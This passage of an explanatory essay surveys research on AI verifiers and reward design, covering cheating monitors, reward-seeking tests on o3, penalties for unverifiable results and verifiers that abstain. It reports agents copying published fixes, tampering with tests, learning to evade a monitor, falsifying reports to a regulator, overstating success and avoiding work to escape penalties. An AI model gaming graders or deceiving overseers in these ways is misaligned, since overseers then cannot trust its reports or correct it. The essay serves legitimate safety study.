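One organization's judgment of its own tasks may not apply elsewhere. Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmark scores differ from performance on real work. Benchmarks mostly contain tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on them. Real work also requires finding background information and using many tools, so a gap would probably remain even if developers didn't train models for benchmarks.

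### Verifiers that improve with the agent

The Qwen team argues that no fixed verifier can keep guiding a model as the model becomes more capable. According to *The Verification Horizon*, a verifier must be practical to use at scale, measure what the user wants, and withstand a model that is learning to exploit it. Software tests are easy to run at scale and fairly robust, but they cover only a small part of what users want. Expert reviewers assess much more of it and are hard to fool, but there aren't enough of them. Language models that act as judges are also easy to run at scale and can assess many qualities, but a stronger model learns to exploit them.

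The team's best evidence comes from training a Qwen model to fix real software problems. The researchers first removed some obvious shortcuts, such as later versions of the code that contained the solution, then searched the remaining attempts for suspicious behavior. In about 4 percent of them, the agent retrieved material that contained the solution. Those attempts passed the tests 72 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent overall. Attempts that tampered with the tests passed less often than average, so blocking the most obvious kinds of cheating had reduced the reward for them.

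Next, the researchers added a monitor that reads the agent's whole command history and penalizes suspicious steps, such as opening the original fix online. Periodically during training, another AI checked recent attempts for new tricks, and the researchers added the recurring ones to the monitor's list. The table gives averages over three benchmarks, and the totals are the sums of the other two rows.

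| Result | Trained without monitor | Trained with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a flagged shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

With the monitor, the model solved 50% more problems without a flagged shortcut, although a developer who looked only at the total would conclude that the monitor had made the model worse. A passed test shows little about an agent's ability if the agent may have copied the answer, so the monitor was penalizing a kind of unclear verdict. Here the penalty moved effort toward useful work, because a new problem has no published fix to copy.

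But the same monitor set the penalty and counted the shortcuts, so the figures would look just as good if the model had partly learned to avoid detection. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. Regularly updating the monitor reduces this danger but can't rule it out. A fairer measurement would use a second monitor that played no part in training.

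The broader claim that every fixed verifier eventually fails goes beyond this evidence. The paper supports it with Rice's theorem, which implies that no single procedure can decide for every possible program whether it behaves as intended. But the theorem doesn't rule out checking a particular program. A proof checker such as Lean stays reliable however capable the model becomes, provided someone has stated correctly what the model must prove. The argument is stronger for web pages and open-ended requests, where nobody can state in advance everything the user wants.

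Users can judge most directly whether an agent did what they wanted, but their replies usually don't give a clear verdict. The Qwen team used a model to classify professional software engineers' replies to a coding assistant in more than 125,000 working sessions. Excluding the first request in each session, 76.6 percent of the replies were neutral, 20.0 percent were negative and 3.5 percent were positive. When the assistant did well, users typically just went on to the next request.

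In the night nurse example, a penalty could help because an unclear verdict was some evidence of bad work. But when a user moves on without comment, their silence suggests that the work was acceptable. Penalizing every neutral reply would punish a lot of good work and encourage the assistant to fish for praise.

Verifiers that are too lenient seem to do more damage than ones that are too strict. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes an experiment in which models explained decisions under rules written as code, so a program could determine the right decision and the right reasons. The researchers then trained models with deliberately flawed verifiers. As a verifier's errors grew, the damage rose 2.3 times as steeply when it was too lenient as when it was too strict. This favors strictness when a verdict is in doubt, but the experiment used one training method and small models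 with 4 billion parameters. The researchers also assigned the tasks, so the models couldn't respond to a strict verifier by choosing easier work.

### Measuring whether a model works for its grader

Any of these behaviors could come from narrow habits that happened to earn rewards, or from reward-seeking, in which a model thinks about what its grader rewards and acts accordingly. If the grader changes, a narrow habit stays much the same, but a reward-seeker changes its behavior as soon as it learns what the new grader rewards.

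In one test, a user asked an OpenAI model for a random odd number. Stray text nearby indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. But models may distrust such text or act on it without saying so, which makes tests like this unreliable.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, developed a better test in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They change what the model believes by training it further on invented articles, papers and textbook pages. One copy of the model learns that graders prefer a certain style of code while another authority, such as the user, prefers the opposite style. A second copy learns the reverse.

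Suppose the style, f, is the list comprehension, a compact way to build a list in Python, and the opposite is an ordinary loop. The measure is

grader gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f and the user prefers the opposite − rate of f when the user prefers f and the grader prefers the opposite

If the first copy uses list comprehensions 70 percent of the time and the second 40 percent, the grader gap is 30 points. A model that ignores both preferences has a gap of zero, and one that follows the user's preference has a negative gap. The gap is a difference between two copies, so a model's existing tendency to use list comprehensions doesn't affect it. Giving the grader and the user opposite preferences also rules out that the model follows the grader's preference only because it assumes the user shares it.

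The researchers checked the method on models whose motives they partly knew. Redwood Research had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to exploit loopholes in its reward. This version's average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The gap changed much less in a second model, on which the training had a weaker effect.

They then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a long reinforcement learning run. The grader gap tended to grow during training. When the invented documents set two other authorities against each other, such as the user and OpenAI's leadership, the gap stayed close to zero. The model was therefore becoming more sensitive to graders in particular, not to instructions in general.

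The same happened in tests of honesty. In one test, the model could avoid bad consequences only by falsifying reports to a regulator. One copy of the model had learned that graders reward finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The two copies behaved similarly early in training, but by late in training their beliefs about the grader made a large difference to whether they falsified the reports. A second test, in which the model had to break a promise to a supervisor to complete its task, gave the same result.

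A penalty for unclear verification would probably affect the later versions more than the earlier ones, for better or worse. Such a model has a reason to be honest if it believes that graders catch false reports, but if it believes that they reward a tidy report without checking the work, it has a reason to write one. It may also behave differently when it thinks nobody is grading, like the dishonest agency that delivers every audited project and steals the money for the rest.

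OpenAI had given these versions of o3 no safety training, so the results don't show how its released models behave. Højmark and colleagues warn that safety training may not remove the tendency. Training that punishes falsified logs could make the model value honesty, or it could teach the model only that graders now reward honesty. Either way, the model would behave the same while its work was being graded.

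## Training rules that penalize what cannot be verified

If a model's behavior depends on what its grader rewards, then how the grader scores results it can't confirm or refute can affect that behavior. Some scoring rules give no credit for anything a test can't confirm. Others penalize only clear faults, or apply little or no penalty when an agent admits that it doesn't know.

### Reasons that count only if a test confirms them

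Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?*, study an AI agent that designs prediction programs, for example to judge whether a bank's customer is a good credit risk. The agent chooses which facts to use, a type of model and its settings, and it gives reasons for its choices. The Rationale Consistency Score tests those reasons. If the agent says that a customer's savings matter, the system removes the savings data, retrains the program and measures how far its accuracy falls. The score is the average fall:

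score = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

Here n is the number of reasons, and each d is the fall in accuracy for one reason, or zero if accuracy doesn't fall.

The working system also treats very small falls as zero because they could be noise. A true reason with a very small effect therefore scores no better than a false one, and both raise n, so the average penalizes unclear verification.

Suppose an agent gives eight reasons. The first adds 10 percentage points of accuracy, the next six add 3 points each, and the last adds nothing. The score is 28/8 = 3.5. If the agent leaves out the last reason, the score rises to 28/7 = 4, which is 8/7 of what it was.

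Removing an empty reason loses nothing. But the agent can then raise the score to 10 by dropping the six reasons worth 3 points each. The design stays the same, but the reader loses six true explanations of it.

Lee and colleagues call this claim minimization. It is the reverse of the padding in American doctors' notes, where billing rules counted items instead of averaging them. Adding up the falls would bring the padding back, since an empty reason would not lower the score. A developer could add them up but subtract a small penalty for each reason, much like the fee that Takáts proposes for bank reports. With a penalty of 1 point per reason, the agent in the example scores 21 for the seven true reasons, 20 for all eight and 9 for the first alone.

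### An agent that did not find the trick

The researchers tested whether an agent would discover claim minimization on six design tasks, with three runs for each setting. A search procedure prompted a language model for 16 to 19 designs per run and rated each one by its accuracy plus a weight times the score. They raised the weight in steps from 0 to 20.

The higher weights changed which designs won. At a weight of 5, the search picked a design other than the most accurate one in 78 percent of runs. But the lists of reasons did not get significantly shorter on any task as the weight increased. On the credit task, they averaged between 10.6 and 12.2 reasons at every weight.

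The model could write shorter lists. When the researchers explained the scoring rule and told it to give fewer reasons, it gave 18 to 35 percent fewer on four of the six tasks and almost the same number on the other two.

Lee and colleagues describe the negative result as "largely structural" rather than calling it robustness. The feedback to the model included its scores but not the number of reasons, and the model made at most 38 proposals per run, even in a longer version of the experiment. The working system also tests several reasons together when the agent names three or more important facts, so dropping one may not change the score. The search also didn't train the model. It recorded which kinds of design did well and included that in the next prompt. Reinforcement learning would make the trick much more likely to spread.

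In another test, the agent could check the effect of removing a fact before it committed to its reasons. On the credit task, the share of its reasons that passed rose from 40 to 50 percent, while the score on new data dropped from 0.034 to 0.016. However, the system caps each fall at 0.02 for designs that use ten facts or fewer, and the cap applied to all the winning designs from the agent that could check. Those designs couldn't have scored 0.034 however good their reasons were, so the lower score doesn't by itself show that the agent chose safe reasons over informative ones.

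The researchers also found that including the score lowered accuracy on new data from 79 to 68 percent in one task, sorting product descriptions. They consider this their most direct evidence that such a verifier can backfire, but the evidence is weak because the score influenced the search less in that task than in any other.

### Penalizing only clear faults

Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, propose penalizing only actions that a program can recognize as wrong. Their method is meant for agents that make phone calls for people. An agent that calls outside business hours may settle a billing dispute sooner, so a reward for settled disputes won't teach it to wait. The method keeps that reward and adds a program that checks each action against fixed rules, penalizing forbidden actions and giving credit for required ones.

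The penalty also helps when every attempt fails. Training of this kind compares attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing from four failures that all score 0. If the four attempts broke 0, 1, 1 and 3 rules and each breach loses 1 point, the average score is −1.25. The attempt with no breaches scores 1.25 above that average, so the model learns to break fewer rules.

The researchers trained a small model to carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. Some of the available commands destroy data. The table gives averages over five runs.

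| Result | Reward for the outcome only | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Violations per attempt | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Productive actions per attempt | about 4 | about 13 |

Violations fell by more than 80 percent, and the agent didn't become passive. Li and Shi describe the success rates as statistically equal, but both rates are so low and vary so much between runs that the penalty could have halved the success rate without producing a detectable difference. On simpler artificial tasks, where success was high, the penalty removed nearly all violations without lowering success.

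They offer four rules for designing such a penalty:

- Penalize a specific action that a program can recognize, never a lack of progress. The easiest way to avoid unproductive steps is to take no steps.
- Keep the reward for the outcome as the main reason to act.
- Pair each penalty with a credit for the correct action.
- Make sure the model tries the correct action early in training, if necessary by showing it examples, and choose a target that it can't fake.

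The second rule has the clearest support. In an experiment that trained a model to write Lean proofs and only penalized steps that Lean rejected, the model's success fell to zero in all three runs. The model could avoid every penalty by not attempting a proof. Similarly, a nurse would turn down work if the penalty were far above its useful range.

A penalty for unclear verdicts can easily break the first rule. An unclear verdict reflects a missing record, not a forbidden action, and an agent can avoid such verdicts by avoiding the work that produces them. This happened in simulated airline customer service, where a general rule required the agent to confirm before taking certain actions, and the agent soon stopped taking them. Rules drawn from the airline's own policies did less damage, but with one set of them the average reward for handling customers' requests reached only 0.35, compared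 with 0.50 without any. Such rules can establish that a change to a booking is allowed, but not that the customer wants it.

In an experiment on fixing software bugs, this kind of training made a model busier but no more useful. The model earned credit for running tests and editing code, and was penalized for repeating failed commands or leaving edits untested. By the end of training, it ran tests about 8 times per attempt in one run and about 13 in another, several times as often as a model trained only on outcomes. Both models fixed essentially no bugs. Li and Shi see the frequent testing as good discipline that a more capable model might turn into repairs, but here it gave the program's owner only a record that looked diligent.

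The fourth rule also limits what can apply the penalty. In one comparison, a copy of the model checked for violations instead of the program. It caught every violation, but about 6 percent of the violations it reported were false, and the agents trained with its penalties completed no tasks. Agents trained with the program's penalties had an average success rate of 33 percent across three runs. The spread between those runs is what one complete success and two complete failures would produce, so even the better method was unreliable.

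### Learning only from failures

*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* is about training with one-sided checks, where only a failure is solid evidence. Before training, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote programs for three benchmarks. Of the programs that passed the tests supplied with each problem, between 21 and 65 percent were wrong. On logic puzzles, 73 percent of the answers that passed the constraint checks were wrong.

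The usual training method would reward all these answers. The negative-only method makes failed answers less likely and treats passed answers as unlabeled, using them only to decide how strongly to penalize the failures. If 4 of 16 answers to a problem pass, each of the 12 failures has a weight of 4/16, or 0.25. If all 16 fail, the weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, because the failures don't indicate what would work better.

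This protects training from false passes, but it also moves training away from hard problems. If one of 16 answers to a problem passes, the 15 failures each get a weight of 1/16, for a total of about 0.94. If eight pass, the eight failures each get a weight of 1/2, for a total of 4.

The table gives the share of programming-contest problems for which at least one attempt was right.

| Attempts per problem | Before training | Usual method | Negative-only method |
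|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 37.2% | 26.9% |
| 16 | 41.2% | 43.8% | 50.5% |
| 512 | 51.1% | 48.5% | 67.0% |

The usual method is much better for someone who takes the model's first answer, even though it rewards some wrong programs. The negative-only method is better for someone who can collect many answers and pick out the right one. Picking it out takes a better verifier than the tests used in training, and the method is meant for developers who have no such verifier. Its advantage at 16 attempts is therefore worth less in practice than it appears in the table, unless the user can check answers in a way the developer couldn't.

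The method carried over to new problems. A model trained with it on one benchmark solved 29.5 percent of problems on three others within 16 attempts. A model trained with the usual method solved 23.3 percent, slightly less than the untrained model's 23.7 percent.

### Credit for saying "I don't know"

An agent can also report an unclear result itself by saying it doesn't know the answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models make up facts partly because most tests reward guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess can only help. They want the makers of existing benchmarks to change their scoring, because a few new tests for made-up facts would leave the old incentive in place. In a talk of the same title about this work, Vempala proposes giving 1 point for a right answer, 0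 for expressing uncertainty and a negative score for an error.

The size of the negative score determines how sure a model must be before it answers. Let p be the chance that its answer is right and c the cost of an error. Answering is worth p − (1 − p)c on average, which is positive only if

p > c / (1 + c)

To make the model answer only when it is more than t sure, the grader sets

c = t / (1 − t)

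For a threshold of 75 percent, c is 0.75/0.25 = 3. At 90 percent confidence, answering has an expected score of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points, so the model answers. At 60 percent, the expected score is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 points, so the model does better to say that it doesn't know.

Suppose the grader also takes away u points for "I don't know". The model then answers whenever p is above (c − u)/(1 + c). With c = 3, a penalty of 1 point lowers the threshold from 75 to 50 percent, and a penalty of 3 points lowers it to zero. When "I don't know" is penalized as much as an error, the model has a reason to answer every question. A penalty meant to remove unclear results would turn them into wrong answers, much as the penalty for a blank observation sheet gave ward staff a reason to invent checks.

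But a high penalty for errors can also make a model less useful. If a right answer gains the user one point and a wrong answer loses one, the user benefits on average whenever the model answers with more than 50 percent confidence. A model that answers only above 75 percent confidence would withhold every answer between 50 and 75 percent. Each answer withheld at 60 percent confidence would have gained the user 0.2 points on average.

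Vempala calls the work "entirely theoretical". The calculation also assumes that the model knows how likely it is to be right and that the grader can recognize a right answer, so it offers little help when the verifier can't.

### Making the verifier look harder

A verifier that can't tell whether an agent succeeded may be able to collect more evidence. *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that operate a computer through its screen. A model called the Judge reads the record of the agent's actions and the latest screenshots, then gives a verdict of success, failure or uncertain. If the verdict is uncertain, the Judge sends a second model to inspect the computer, for example by opening a settings menu that no screenshot showed. It can do this up to twice.

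The researchers trained the Judge with the following rewards:

| Judge's final verdict | Without inspection | After inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Still uncertain | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Here the penalty for an unclear verdict falls on the verifier, which can reduce its uncertainty by inspecting. Suppose an inspection would make the Judge's verdict right 90 percent of the time. Inspecting is then worth 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.6 on average, so the Judge should decide without inspecting only if it is already more than about 76 percent sure.

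The rewards also discourage the Judge from answering "uncertain" when an inspection doesn't settle the question. After an inspection, a verdict chosen by coin toss earns 0.2 on average, while "uncertain" is penalized by 1. Some of the verdicts that look clear may therefore be guesses. Even so, training raised a 4-billion-parameter Judge's agreement with the benchmarks' own checking programs from 69.6 to 74.1 percent, averaged over three benchmarks. GPT-5.4 reached 68.7 percent in the same role.

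The researchers then trained an agent using the trained Judge's verdicts, with a reward of 1 for "success" and 0 for anything else, including an unclear verdict. The checking programs, which played no part in the reward, measured whether the agent completed its tasks. Before training, the agent completed 123 of 280 tasks at least once in four attempts. This rose to 132 after training with the trained Judge and to 128 after training with an untrained one. The trained Judge wrongly rejected 4.6 percent of successful attempts, compared with 10.0 percent for the untrained Judge.

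A gain of nine tasks is small, but an outside measure of completed work confirms it. Stricter checking helped this agent because the verifier did the extra checking, so the agent didn't have to spend effort proving its success.

### When the verifier declines to decide

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a different paper whose system has the same name, lets the verifier abstain. The verifier first explores the computer to learn where evidence might be, then lists the task's requirements and checks each one on the screen or in stored files. It never counts the agent's statement that it finished the task as proof. It rejected about 80 percent of false reports of success, so it is a possible remedy for coding agents that overstate what they have done.

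The researchers count an abstention as a failure when they calculate accuracy. We can work out from their figures how often that was wrong. The table's two right-hand columns follow from the reported accuracy, errors and abstentions.

| Benchmark | Share decided | Accuracy when decided | Success rate, all attempts | Success rate, undecided attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone) | 82% | 95.1% | about 45% | about 31% |
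| OSWorld (desktop) | 78% | 88.7% | about 44% | about 53% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 70% | 91.6% | about 24% | about 26% |

On the phone tasks, an unclear verdict was some evidence of bad work, although only about 13 attempts received one. On the other two benchmarks, attempts with unclear verdicts had succeeded at least as often as the rest. Penalizing unclear verdicts there would have penalized good work as well as bad, while still giving the agent a reason to prefer tasks with visible results.

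However, these agents had not trained against this verifier. If unclear verdicts are not penalized, such training could make an unclear verdict a worse sign than it is now. Sun and colleagues want abstentions to keep unsupported labels out of training data, but they did not test the effect by training an agent.

In tests on phone tasks, the verifier also abstained less often when it could check stored files as well as the screen, and it did not accept more failures as successes.

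### Letting the agent appeal

Sometimes the agent knows why a task can't produce a clear result, such as a missing file or ambiguous instructions. If its only choices are to fail or to trick the verifier, training may teach it the trick. A speculative remedy is to let the agent appeal with evidence that a separate judge can check, such as a directory listing without the promised file. If the judge upholds the appeal, the developer discards the attempt or repairs the task. If nobody can settle the appeal, the developer can leave the attempt out of training.

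To discourage false appeals, the agent also states the probability q that the judge will uphold its appeal. It then loses

(q − y)²

where y is 1 if the judge upholds the appeal and 0 if not. This is the Brier score, and it rewards accurate probabilities. If the true chance is 70 percent, an agent that states 70 percent loses 0.21 on average, while one that claims certainty loses 0.30.

The score removes the reason to exaggerate, but not every reason to appeal. An agent loses nothing by filing a hopeless appeal with a stated probability of zero, yet the appeal still takes up the judge's time. An agent that expects a false appeal to fool the judge can accurately report that it will probably succeed, keep a good score and escape a bad mark. A small penalty for rejected appeals would discourage hopeless ones, but catching persuasive false appeals requires a better judge.

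An agent could also avoid the score by never appealing. Developers could counter this by stopping the agent at random moments and asking it for the probability that an appeal would succeed, or by including tasks they know to be impossible. Appeals may be most useful for finding broken tasks and verifiers, which developers could then fix to reduce unclear verdicts.

### The experiment that is missing

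None of these experiments both varies only the penalty for an unclear verdict and independently measures real value. Lee and colleagues vary the weight of a score that also rewards clear results. Li and Shi penalize proven violations. Wang and colleagues independently measure completed tasks, but they compare different verifiers and always reward an unclear verdict the same as a failure.

Wang and colleagues' system already contains most of what such an experiment would need. Researchers could train copies of one agent with the same verifier and the same rewards for clear verdicts, and vary only the reward for "uncertain". One copy would get the same reward as for a failure, another would get a lower one, and a third would have its unclear attempts left out of training. Researchers would then use the checking programs to count the tasks each copy completed. To test for displacement, they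 would also have to let the agents choose among tasks that differ in value and in how easily the verifier can check them. The tasks would have to be harder to verify than those Wang and colleagues used, because less than 2 percent of the verdicts in their training runs remained uncertain.
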